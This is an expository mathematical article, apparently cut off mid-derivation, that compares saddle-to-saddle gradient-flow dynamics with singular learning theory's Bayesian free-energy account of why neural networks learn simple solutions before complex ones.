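# Saddle-to-saddle learning and the Bayesian free-energy account of why networks learn simple solutions first

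## Two explanations of why simple solutions come first

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. When the weights start out very small, the loss often falls in steps, with long flat stretches each followed by a sudden drop. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle learning. After the first drop the network computes something simple, and after each later drop it computes something a little more complicated.

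Two theories each derive an order from simple solutions to complex ones. The first follows the path of the weights during training and explains the steps by the shape of the loss along that path. The second is singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics. It works out which weights are most probable given $n$ examples, without modeling a training path. As $n$ grows, the most probable weights change from simple solutions to complex ones. Whether the two orders are the same, and if so for the same reason, is an open problem.

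### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows a step has one weight per layer. It multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and then by $b$, so it computes $f(x) = abx$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, reduced the training of much larger networks to copies of this one. Suppose the correct answer is always $sx$ for some positive number $s$, and the inputs have an average square of one. Half the average squared error is then

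$$L(a,b) = \tfrac12 (s-ab)^2 .$$

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. In the limit of very small steps it becomes gradient flow, a differential equation in training time $t$:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab).$$

A critical point is a setting of the weights where both right-hand sides are zero, so that nothing moves. This network has a whole curve of them, the hyperbola $ab = s$, where the fit is perfect. It has one more at $a = b = 0$, where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is $s^2/2$. Along the line $a = b$ the loss falls away from that point, since it equals $\tfrac12(s-a^2)^2$. Along $a = -b$ it rises, since it equals $\tfrac12(s+a^2)^2$. A critical point with some directions leading downhill and others uphill is a saddle. (More loosely, and throughout what follows,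 a saddle is any critical point from which some direction still leads downhill.)

Close to the origin the product $ab$ is negligible, and the equations become $da/dt \approx sb$ and $db/dt \approx sa$. The sum $a+b$ therefore grows like $e^{st}$ while the difference $a-b$ shrinks like $e^{-st}$. If the weights start at a typical size $\varepsilon$, the initialization scale, the sum takes about $\frac1s\log(1/\varepsilon)$ units of time to reach ordinary size. With $s = 1$ that is 4.6 units for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 9.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. The loss depends on the product of the two weights, so it hardly changes for most of this time, while both are tiny, and this flat stretch is called a plateau.

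When $a = b$, the product $ab$ then rises from $0.1s$ to $0.9s$ in about $2.2/s$ units of time, however small the initial weights were. As $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, only the plateau lengthens without limit, so the loss curve approaches a step on the scale of the whole run. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives the same two timescales for networks with many weights per layer. The wait near each saddle grows with the logarithm of the inverse initialization scale, and the move to the next saddle takes time of order one.

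An order of learning requires more than one step, so the network needs several inputs and outputs, which makes $a$ and $b$ matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its possible outputs. A rank-zero matrix sends every input to zero, and a rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of one fixed vector. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a positive singular value that gives its size. The input directions of different pieces are at right angles, and so are the output directions. The modes of the task are the pieces of the input-output correlation matrix, which is the average of output times input over the data. The strength of a mode is its singular value.

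The two-weight network has a single mode of strength $s$, and training takes it from rank zero to rank one. A larger linear network learns each mode in roughly the same way, with a wait followed by a drop in the loss. The wait is proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns stronger modes first. Between drops, the weights stay near a saddle where the network has learned only the strongest few modes.

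*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) uses a measure of simplicity that extends beyond linear networks. This measure, effective width, is the smallest number of units the architecture needs to express the function the network currently computes. In a linear network, it is the rank. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, it corresponds to the number of kinks in the function. In an attention model, the type behind today's language models, it is the number of attention heads.

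The first explanation applies to training from particular starting weights, and the order it predicts can fail to appear when training starts from others. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the initialization scale gradually shortens the plateaus, although at intermediate scales the network still learns solutions of roughly increasing complexity. With large random starting weights, the staircase generally disappears.

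### What a Bayesian model assigns to each region

Bayesian inference does not pick one setting of the weights. It spreads probability over all of them. Write $w$ for the full list of weights and $\varphi(w)$ for the prior, the distribution before any data. Let $L_n(w)$ be the average, over $n$ examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to the correct answer. (If the model treats the outputs as correct up to Gaussian noise of unit variance, this is half the squared error plus a constant, so it is the same loss as before.) The posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, is proportional to

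$$\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)} .$$

The integral of this expression over all $w$ is the probability that the model as a whole gives to the data, and the free energy $F_n$ is minus the logarithm of that integral. The free energy $F_n(W)$ of a region $W$ of parameter space, called a phase, is defined the same way, with the integral restricted to $W$. A phase's share of the posterior is proportional to $e^{-F_n(W)}$, so a phase whose free energy is 5 lower than another's has about 150 times as much probability. Small differences in free energy therefore produce large differences in probability, and nearly all of the posterior usually lies in one phase.

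Watanabe's central result says how the free energy of a phase grows with the number of examples. If $w^*$ is the best setting in the phase, then

$$F_n(W) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where the last term stays bounded, in probability, as $n$ grows. The first term measures fit. The second measures complexity, through the learning coefficient $\lambda$. The whole number $m$ is the multiplicity, and its term matters much less: at a million examples $\log n$ is 13.8 and $\log\log n$ is 2.6. In rough comparisons people keep only $F \approx nL + \lambda\log n$, with $L$ the loss averaged over the distribution of the data and not over the sample.

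### What the learning coefficient measures

The coefficient $\lambda$ describes how much room there is near the best setting. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks like $\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log(1/\epsilon))^{m-1}$, which defines both $\lambda$ and $m$.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works out two cases. For a single weight with excess loss $w^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, the qualifying settings form an interval of length $2\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$. For two weights with excess loss $a^2b^2$ on the square from $-1$ to $1$, the minimum is not a point. It is the pair of axes, which cross at the origin, and the qualifying settings form a thin neighbourhood around that cross. Its area is

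$$4\sqrt\epsilon\,\bigl(1+\tfrac12\log(1/\epsilon)\bigr),$$

which gives $\lambda = 1/2$ again, now with $m = 2$. An ordinary bowl in two weights, $a^2+b^2$, has a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$ and so $\lambda = 1$.

At a tolerance of 0.0001, the qualifying settings fill 5.6% of the square for $a^2b^2$ and less than 0.01% for the bowl. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold cuts the bowl's share by a factor of 100, but the share for $a^2b^2$ by a factor of only about 7. When the target slope $s$ is zero, the loss of the two-weight network is $a^2b^2$ up to a factor of two, so near its best settings the network is about as complex as a model with one weight.

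For a model with $d$ weights and an isolated, bowl-shaped minimum, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. It is typically smaller for singular models, in which different settings of the weights can compute the same function. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) computed the same exponent around one particular setting of the weights and interpreted it as the number of extra bits needed to specify a good enough setting each time the tolerance is halved.

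This volume enters the free energy through the integral of $e^{-nL}$. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing to the integral, and settings within about $1/n$ contribute almost fully. The integral is therefore close to $e^{-nL(w^*)}$ times the volume at tolerance $1/n$, which scales as $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives the fit term, the complexity term and the multiplicity term. Watanabe's proof must also handle how the loss on a finite sample fluctuates around its average, but the $\lambda\log n$ term comes from the volume of nearby settings.

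*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) lists several conditions that the result needs. The weights must lie in a closed and bounded set, and the prior must be smooth. The average loss must be real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. The last condition concerns the logarithm of the ratio between an example's probability under the best setting of the weights and its probability under another setting. The mean square of this log ratio must be at most a constant multiple of its mean. If this last condition fails, the free energy grows differently.

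Of these assumptions, analyticity fits practical networks least well, because ReLU units have a kink. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), a study of noisy gradient descent that makes the same assumption, leaves networks with such units to a separate theory. The prior must also put some probability on the singular settings for them to count, but Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero there. Watanabe notes that with this prior $\lambda$ is at least $d/2$, so singular solutions lose their advantage.

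The volume argument is also limited to minima of the loss, whereas the plateaus of training are at saddles. At a saddle, some nearby settings have lower loss than the saddle itself, so the volume does not shrink to zero and $\lambda$ has no meaning without a new definition, as Levine points out.

### When the posterior changes phase

Take a simple phase with loss $L_1$ and coefficient $\lambda_1$, and a complex phase with lower loss $L_2$ and higher coefficient $\lambda_2$. Write $\Delta L = L_1 - L_2$ for the drop in loss and $\Delta\lambda = \lambda_2 - \lambda_1$ for the rise in complexity, both positive. The two free energies are equal when $nL_1 + \lambda_1\log n = nL_2 + \lambda_2\log n$, that is, when

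$$n\,\Delta L = \Delta\lambda\,\log n .$$

The solution is the critical sample size. Below it, the right-hand side is larger and most of the probability lies in the simple phase. Above it, the left-hand side is larger, because $n$ outgrows $\log n$, and most of the probability lies in the complex phase. This change is a Bayesian transition. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gives the equivalent condition that the switch happens once $\log n/n$ falls below the ratio of the loss drop to the complexity rise.

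If the phase with lower loss also had lower $\lambda$, it would have lower free energy at every sample size, and no transition would occur. The rule therefore implies that, leaving bounded terms aside, every Bayesian transition goes from a phase with higher loss and lower $\lambda$ to one with lower loss and higher $\lambda$.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, provide numbers for the rule. Their model compresses six features into two dimensions, and its critical points arrange the features as regular polygons. The pentagon has loss 0.06874 and $\lambda = 7$, and the hexagon has loss 0.04819 and $\lambda = 8.5$. With $\Delta L = 0.02055$ and $\Delta\lambda = 1.5$, the rule predicts that the two phases balance at about 445 examples. The expansion also has a bounded term, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the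 prior's contribution to it is about 2.75 higher for the hexagon. Including that contribution raises the critical sample size to 601, so the simple rule's estimate is the right order of magnitude but about a quarter too low. At smaller sample sizes, the bounded terms can determine whether a transition exists at all. This is a weakness of the rule, because the expansion holds for large $n$ and the rule applies it at a particular, sometimes modest, $n$.

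### Training time and sample size

Both explanations yield a sequence that runs from simple and inaccurate to complex and accurate, but the saddle-to-saddle sequence unfolds over training time and the Bayesian one over the number of examples. On a fixed set of 1,000 examples, gradient flow passes through a series of states, while the posterior is a single, fixed distribution. To see the Bayesian sequence, one has to compute a separate posterior for 100 examples, for 200, and so on.

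The two explanations differ even more in the limit of unlimited data. The two-weight calculation above doesn't depend on $n$, so its plateau and drop remain when the loss is an average over infinitely many examples. In the Bayesian account, the progression from simple to complex solutions has already finished in that limit, because all the probability lies in the phases with the lowest loss.

Gradient flow also depends on where it starts and can only go downhill from there, whereas the posterior has no starting point, and its relative weighting of regions doesn't depend on how far apart they are. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no necessary relation between a Bayesian transition and a dynamical transition, in which the training trajectory moves from the neighbourhood of one critical point to that of another. Their example is the switch from pentagon to hexagon, which occurs in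 the posterior but which they never saw in a training run.

A correspondence between training time and sample size would connect the two explanations. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) hypothesizes that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the noisy version of gradient descent that practitioners use, behaves at step $t$ like the posterior for some sample size that increases with $t$. Nobody has derived this in general. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) attributes the resemblance to an "as-yet-unknown principle", and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says that the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to stages in SGD training is only conjectured.

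A matching order alone would be weak evidence for the hypothesis. Strong agreement would mean that training passes through the same phases as the posterior in the same order, and that a mapping between training steps and sample sizes, fitted on one task, predicts the timing of the phases on another.

The orders could also match because both depend on some third quantity. In a linear network, a strong mode escapes the saddle quickly, and learning it also reduces the loss a lot (by $s^2/2$, with inputs scaled as above), which lowers its critical sample size. Mode strength would then explain both orders, and $\lambda$ would play no part in the training dynamics. Varying the initialization scale is one way to tell these cases apart, because the scale changes the waiting times of gradient flow but does not appear in the posterior.

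The explanations compete where their predictions differ. One such case would be a training run that learned two features in the opposite order from the one implied by their critical sample sizes. Another would be a drop in loss accompanied by a clear fall in $\lambda$, if the sample size is large enough for the bounded terms not to matter.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) was an early test of timing. It applied the Arrhenius law from chemistry, in which the waiting time for a reaction grows exponentially with the energy barrier. The study compared the free-energy difference between two phases with the time training took to move between them, both in a network learning modular addition and in the superposition model. The Arrhenius relation held only partly. One reason may be that the free-energy difference between two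 phases is not the height of the barrier between them. The study leaves open how to estimate that barrier in a principled way.

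## Linear networks learn singular modes in order of strength

A two-layer linear network computes $W_2W_1x$, where $W_1$ maps the input to a layer of hidden units and $W_2$ maps the hidden units to the outputs. It can express only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the gradient of each matrix depends on the other. Saxe and colleagues found starting weights from which training splits exactly into independent copies of the two-weight network, one for each mode of the task.

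### From matrices to one equation per mode

The derivation assumes whitened inputs, which means that different input coordinates are uncorrelated and each has an average square of one. Write $\Sigma$ for the input-output correlation matrix. Half the average squared error is then $\tfrac12\|\Sigma-W_2W_1\|^2$ plus a constant, where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, and gradient flow becomes

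$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top(\Sigma - W_2W_1), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (\Sigma - W_2W_1)W_1^\top .$$

Now split $\Sigma$ into its modes, $\Sigma = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the input directions, the columns of $U$ are the output directions, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strengths. Suppose the weights start in the form $W_1 = RPV^\top$ and $W_2 = UQR^\top$, with $P$ and $Q$ diagonal and the columns of $R$ perpendicular and of unit length. These weights are aligned: the first layer sends each mode's input direction to its own direction among the hidden units, and the second layer sends that hidden direction to the mode's output direction. After substitution, $U$, $V$ and $R$ drop out:

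$$\frac{dP}{dt} = Q(S-QP), \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = (S-QP)P .$$

Every matrix here is diagonal, so the right-hand sides are diagonal too, and weights that start aligned stay aligned. The aligned weights therefore form an invariant manifold, which is a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once it starts there.

Take one mode of strength $s$, with first-layer weight $p$ and second-layer weight $q$. Let $a = pq$ be the amount of the mode that the network has learned. (In the two-weight network $a$ stood for a single weight; from here on it is the product.) The product rule gives

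$$\frac{da}{dt} = (p^2+q^2)(s-a).$$

Both $p^2$ and $q^2$ change at the rate $2pq(s-pq)$, so their difference stays constant. If the layers start balanced, with $p=q$, they remain balanced, $p^2+q^2$ equals $2a$, and the mode obeys the logistic equation

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

The equation implies that $\ln\frac{a}{s-a}$ rises at the constant rate $2s$. Starting from $a_0$, the solution is

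$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}},$$

an S-shaped curve from $a_0$ up to $s$. It passes $s/2$ at time $\ln(s/a_0-1)/(2s)$, which for small $a_0$ is about

$$t_{1/2} \approx \frac{\ln(s/a_0)}{2s}.$$

If all modes start equally small, the strongest therefore rises first.

### Three modes in sequence

Suppose a task has modes of strength 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each starts at $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, meaning weights of 0.001. The half-rise times are about 21, 31 and 58, respectively. The loss starts at $\tfrac12(0.09+0.04+0.01) = 0.07$, and learning a mode removes its term from the sum.

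| Mode strength | Half-rise time | From 10% to 90% learned | Loss with this and all stronger modes learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21.0 | 17.4 to 24.7 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 30.5 | 25.0 to 36.0 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 57.6 | 46.6 to 68.5 | 0 |

The loss plateaus lie at 0.07, 0.025 and 0.005, but the middle one is hardly flat because the second mode reaches 10% of its final value almost as soon as the first reaches 90%. Around $t=25$ the loss is about 0.021 and still falling at a fifth of its fastest rate. Starting from $a_0 = 10^{-12}$ moves the half-rise times to 44, 65 and 127 and leaves about 12 units of time between the end of the first rise and the start of the second. At an ordinary initialization scale, the loss curve may show only shoulders instead of flat plateaus.

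All three modes grow from the start. At $t=21$, when the strongest is half learned, the second has grown from one millionth to about 0.004, and the third to about 0.00007. When the weights are aligned, each mode grows independently of the others, so the order comes entirely from their different growth rates.

The 2025 survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* labels each family of critical points with a list of zeros and ones that records which modes are present. It also collects proofs that every critical point other than a global minimum is a saddle. Three modes give eight lists, seven of which belong to saddles. From small balanced weights of equal size, gradient flow comes near only three of the seven: those with no modes, only the strongest mode, and only the strongest two. Another saddle contains only the weakest mode, at a loss of 0.065, but the stronger modes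 are already in place by the time that mode has grown. Saxe and colleagues note that if the network has fewer hidden units than the task has modes, training settles on the strongest modes that fit. With two hidden units, the example would end at a loss of 0.005.

Random starting weights are neither aligned nor balanced, so the equations contain extra terms that push the hidden directions of different modes apart until they are nearly perpendicular. This delays learning. To see how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 items with a tree-like hierarchy of features. The logistic curves approximated the measured curves reasonably well. They also came close for a network with tanh units, a smooth nonlinearity, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the task.

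Gradient noise does not change the order much either. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, modeled SGD as gradient flow plus noise whose size depends on the current weights. With aligned, balanced weights, the noisy dynamics also split into one equation per mode. When the labels are exact, the noise along a mode peaks shortly before the network fully learns that mode, then fades to zero. In simulations of a six-layer network with five modes, SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent, but more slowly.

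### What depth changes

With $L$ layers, a mode has one weight in each, and if all of them equal $w$ the learned amount is $a = w^L$. Each weight then obeys $dw/dt = w^{L-1}(s-a)$, which gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = L\,a^{2-2/L}(s-a).$$

For $L=1$ the power of $a$ disappears. Every mode closes the same fraction of its remaining gap per unit of time, so a linear model with a single layer has no order of learning. For $L=2$ the equation is the logistic one. From three layers on, early growth is slower than exponential. Weights that start at size $\varepsilon$ reach ordinary size only after about

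$$\frac{1}{(L-2)\,s\,\varepsilon^{L-2}}$$

units of time, so the wait grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$ and no longer as its logarithm.

Longer waits make the steps in the loss curve more distinct. With initial weights of 0.01 and the same three strengths, a two-layer network has half-rise times of 13, 19 and 35. Its rises last between 7 and 22 units, so they overlap. A three-layer network with the same initial weights has half-rise times of about 330, 490 and 980. Its rises last only about 10, 17 and 43 units, so the loss curve is a clear staircase.

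Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) formalized this comparison as a theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*. They call learning incremental if the stronger of two modes gets most of the way to its final value before the weaker one has moved by more than a small fraction. How small the initial weights must be for this to happen depends on the ratio $r$ of the stronger mode's strength to the weaker's. At depth two, $a_0$ must be exponentially small in $1/(r-1)$, while at depth three or more it need only be polynomially small in $r-1$.

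The difference is large when two modes have similar strengths. Suppose the strengths are 0.22 and 0.20, and the first mode must reach 90% before the second reaches 10%. At depth two, the logistic equation then requires an $a_0$ below about $7\times10^{-22}$, or weights of about $3\times10^{-11}$. At depth three, the bound that Gissin and colleagues proved guarantees the same separation at $a_0 = 1.9\times10^{-8}$, or weights of about 0.003. They conclude that incremental learning in shallow models is possible but hard to see in practice. They also proved that the depth-two result holds for gradient descent with finite step sizes.

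Depth alone does not necessarily make training slow. Saxe and colleagues calculated that if each network uses the best stable step size, an infinitely deep linear network needs only finitely many more steps than a shallow one, and this delay is inversely proportional to the initial strength of the modes. The long waits and the staircase they produce therefore come from combining depth with small initial weights.

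### Greedy low-rank learning

In the examples so far, the task fixes the modes before training starts, but many problems have no fixed set of modes. In matrix completion, for instance, the goal is to fill in a matrix from a few known entries, and the best second direction depends on what the first has fitted. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, described an algorithm called greedy low-rank learning that covers this case. They use it to describe what gradient flow does as its initial weights become infinitesimally small.

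The algorithm works on a symmetric matrix $M = UU^\top$ and a cost $f(M)$. It begins with $M=0$ and finds the direction in which the cost falls fastest, which is the eigenvector of $-\nabla f(M)$ with the largest eigenvalue $\mu$. It adds a tiny column to $U$ along that direction. Then it runs gradient flow on all the columns until they settle, and repeats the process with the new $-\nabla f(M)$. It stops when no eigenvalue is positive. Earlier columns can move during later rounds, so the rank-two result need not contain the rank-one result.

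For the cost $\tfrac12\|\Sigma-M\|^2$ and a symmetric $\Sigma$ with strengths 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, $-\nabla f(M)$ is $\Sigma - M$. The algorithm then picks the three modes in order of strength, the same order as in the logistic equation. The timing also agrees. If $M$ starts at size $\alpha$, gradient flow spends about $\ln(1/\alpha)/(2\mu)$ units of time near zero before the first direction dominates.

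Greedy low-rank learning was an alternative to a 2017 conjecture by Gunasekar and colleagues, who proposed that gradient descent from small weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). Li and colleagues gave a counterexample in which training converges to the lowest-rank solution, a rank-one matrix, even though another solution has a much smaller nuclear norm.

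The proof covers the first round. For later rounds, Li and colleagues had to assume that the trajectory does not approach the next saddle along an exceptional direction, because it might then leave the saddle in the wrong way or not at all.

### The saddle-to-saddle conjecture

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied the same process in the space of the weights themselves. They began with the question of when a random start is near a saddle at all. Let every hidden layer have $w$ units, and draw the weights at random with variance $w^{-\gamma}$. As the network gets wider, the exponent $\gamma$ determines which kind of critical point is nearby:

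- If $\gamma<1$, the distance to the nearest global minimum shrinks to zero and the distance to the nearest saddle grows without limit.
- If $\gamma=1$, both distances stay of order one.
- If $\gamma>1$, the distance to the nearest saddle shrinks like $w^{-(\gamma-1)/2}$, and the nearest global minimum stays at a distance of order one.

In four-layer networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000, the plateaus disappeared as expected with growing width for $\gamma<1$, kept roughly the same length at $\gamma=1$, and grew longer for $\gamma>1$. A network of width 100 with $\gamma=2$, which means initial weights of typical size 0.01, went through three plateaus when learning to complete a $10\times10$ matrix of rank three.

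Jacot and colleagues' main theorem keeps the width fixed and lets the initialization scale go to zero, which corresponds to an infinite $\gamma$. If the gradient at the origin has a single largest singular value, gradient flow leaves the origin along a path on which the network acts like one with a single hidden unit per layer. The path leads to a critical point of rank one. Unless this point is a global minimum, it is normally a saddle of the full network, even where it is a minimum for the one-unit network inside it. The theorem holds for any smooth convex cost and does not require balanced initialization. The result holds with probability one for two or three layers, but they could guarantee only a probability of one half for more layers, because they could not rule out that the flow gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

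They conjectured that the pattern repeats. In the limit of small weights, the whole trajectory would be a chain of such paths, and the saddle at the end of each would be a critical point of a network one unit wider than the last. Two obstacles prevented a proof. The first is the exceptional direction that Li and colleagues also had to exclude. Random initial weights make such a direction improbable at the origin, but the flow could steer the weights into one before they reach the next saddle. The second arises in networks with more than two layers, where all second derivatives of the loss are zero at the origin but some are positive at the rank-one saddle, so the analysis of the first escape does not apply there.

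Jin, Li and colleagues later proved part of the conjecture in *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent* (2023). They studied matrix sensing, the problem of recovering a matrix from weighted sums of its entries. They showed that gradient descent on $UU^\top$ from small random weights passes close to the best rank-one solution, then the best rank-two solution, and so on up to the true matrix. The distance at each pass goes to zero as the initialization scale does. Their proof splits the weights into a part that can represent the strongest $k$ modes and a remainder. The remainder grows exponentially more slowly and is still negligible when the main part reaches the best rank-$k$ solution.

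The theorem requires distinct singular values and measurements that almost exactly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. For singular values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the permitted relative error is about $2\times10^{-15}$. The theorem therefore establishes how two symmetric layers behave in principle, but this tolerance is too small to give a useful estimate of how many measurements are enough.

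The full chain remains unproved for deeper networks with generic random weights. Work on them has concentrated on the first step, the escape from the origin. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot found a bias toward low rank in this escape in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025).

### Changes during the first plateau

A network's predictions can change while its loss is flat. *The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, October 2026) reports that when training starts from very small weights, classification accuracy can rise, collapse and recover, and that the rise and most of the collapse come before the loss has visibly moved. A classifier picks the class with the largest output, however small that output is, so a network whose outputs are all close to zero can still classify well.

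For two layers, the explanation uses the same growth rates as before but a different start. Random layers are independent, so on average their product contains none of any mode. While the weights are tiny, the average amount of a mode of strength $s$ then grows in proportion to $\sinh(2st)$. For small $t$ this is about $2st$, so the modes of the running example stand in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, as in the target, and the network classifies as the finished network would. Growth then becomes exponential, and the ratio reaches about 56 : 7.5 : 1 at $t=10$ and 2,980 : 55 : 1 at $t=20$. The network now classifies almost as if only its strongest mode existed. If that mode alone is a poor classifier, accuracy falls and recovers only after the weaker modes have grown to full size. The balanced example above skips the early stage because every mode there starts with the same $a_0$.

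Randomness in the initial weights can hide the early stage, but a wide network averages most of it out. Gusev and colleagues proved that accuracy rises and then falls in wide two-layer networks in the limit of vanishing initial weights, under conditions on the data and on the gap between the strongest modes and the rest. They also found a task for which the effect is as large as possible. It assigns each of many inputs a random output, and the strength of a mode is the square root of the number of inputs that share its output. In the limit of a large task and a large network, accuracy rises to 100% during training, drops to zero and, if the network is wide enough, later returns to 100% and stays there. The change in the loss up to the point of lowest accuracy tends to zero in the same limit.

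For networks with three or more layers, the theorem of Jacot and colleagues proves that the fall occurs, with the same probability guarantees. Nobody has yet proved that a deep network with generic random weights also recovers. In experiments, Gusev and colleagues saw the well in both training and test accuracy, in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and in convolutional networks trained on small photographs.

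This finding limits what the order of modes can explain. Rank increases step by step if we count only the modes the network has learned to full size, but the network's decisions can follow a different sequence, reflecting first the whole target, then little more than its strongest mode, and finally the whole target again.

### Where the order breaks down

Large initial weights remove the order even when they are aligned. In the equation $da/dt = (p^2+q^2)(s-a)$, the factor $p^2+q^2$ is always at least the difference between $p^2$ and $q^2$, which stays constant during training. If $p$ starts at 0 and $q$ at 3, the factor stays close to 9 for every mode in the example, so each is half learned after about 0.08 units of time, whatever its strength. Wide random networks with $\gamma<1$ behave similarly, and their product matrix follows nearly the same path as a one-layer linear model.

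When several solutions fit the data, the loss of order affects which one the network learns. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to recover a $30\times30$ matrix of rank one from a fifth of its entries. The test error approached zero when the initial weights were small. Large initial weights led to solutions of almost full rank, with test error about as high as guessing zero for every entry, or higher.

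Two modes with equal singular values, or strengths, grow at the same rate. In a two-layer network, a difference in their starting values shifts their half-rise times by an amount that does not grow as the initialization scale shrinks, so the rank rises by two in a single drop in the loss. Nearly equal strengths have the same effect at any practical initialization scale. Levine chose the initial coefficients so that modes with strengths of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85 would turn on at separate times, in order to show four distinct drops.

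Networks with three or more layers can learn equally strong modes at different times. The wait before a mode rises is proportional to $1/(s\varepsilon^{L-2})$, so if two such modes start with slightly different weights, the time between their rises grows without limit as both weights shrink. The random initial weights determine which mode rises first. This may be why Gusev and colleagues observed an accuracy well in deep networks on a task whose modes are all equally strong, although they proved that accuracy never falls on that task with two layers. Their theory for deep networks does not cover equal strengths.

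Without whitening, a stronger mode can reduce the loss less than a weaker one. Suppose the inputs have average square $v$ along a mode's input direction, and that the modes' input directions are also the principal directions of the inputs, which Saxe and colleagues found to be roughly true of handwritten digits. The mode equation becomes $da/dt = 2a(s-va)$. Early growth still depends on $s$ alone, but learning the mode now reduces the loss by $s^2/(2v)$. A mode with $s=0.3$ and $v=1$ is learned before one with $s=0.2$ and $v=0.25$, but it lowers the loss by only 0.045, compared with 0.08 for the later mode. The critical sample size in the Bayesian account depends on the drop in loss, so in such cases the order in which modes appear as the sample grows may differ from the order in which training learns them.

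A network with a single output has only one mode, because its correlation matrix is a single row. The strength of the mode is the Euclidean length of that row. If the target is 0.3 times the first input plus 0.2 times the second plus 0.1 times the third, the strength is 0.374. From $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, the network learns all three coefficients together, and the loss falls from 0.07 to zero in one drop at about $t=17$. When the same three numbers were spread over three outputs, the loss fell in three drops. A single-output linear network can learn the coefficients one at a time only if each input coordinate has its own weights.

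## Diagonal linear networks switch coordinates on and off

A diagonal linear network gives each input coordinate its own pair of weights. It computes $\sum_i u_iv_ix_i$, which is linear regression with each coefficient written as a product, $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. If the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, each with an average square of one), each coefficient trains as a separate copy of the two-weight network. The diagonal network then learns the target $0.3x_1+0.2x_2+0.1x_3$ in three drops in the loss, while a fully connected network learns it in one. Correlated inputs couple the coefficients, and the network may then learn a coefficient, set it back to zero, and learn it again with the opposite sign.

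### Why small weights favour sparse solutions

Let $L(\beta)$ be half the average squared error. Gradient flow on the weights is

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -v_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_i}, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = -u_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_i},$$

so $u_i^2-v_i^2$ never changes. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, start every $u_i$ at $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ and every $v_i$ at zero. All coefficients then start at zero, and the product rule gives

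$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt} = -2\sqrt{\beta_i^2+\varepsilon^4}\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_i}.$$

Ordinary linear regression has the same equation without the factor $2\sqrt{\beta_i^2+\varepsilon^4}$. Because of this factor, a coefficient moves at a speed roughly proportional to its own size, so coefficients near zero hardly move. Dividing by the factor and integrating gives

$$\beta_i(t) = \varepsilon^2\sinh\bigl(2G_i(t)\bigr), \qquad G_i(t) = -\int_0^t\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_i}\,dt'.$$

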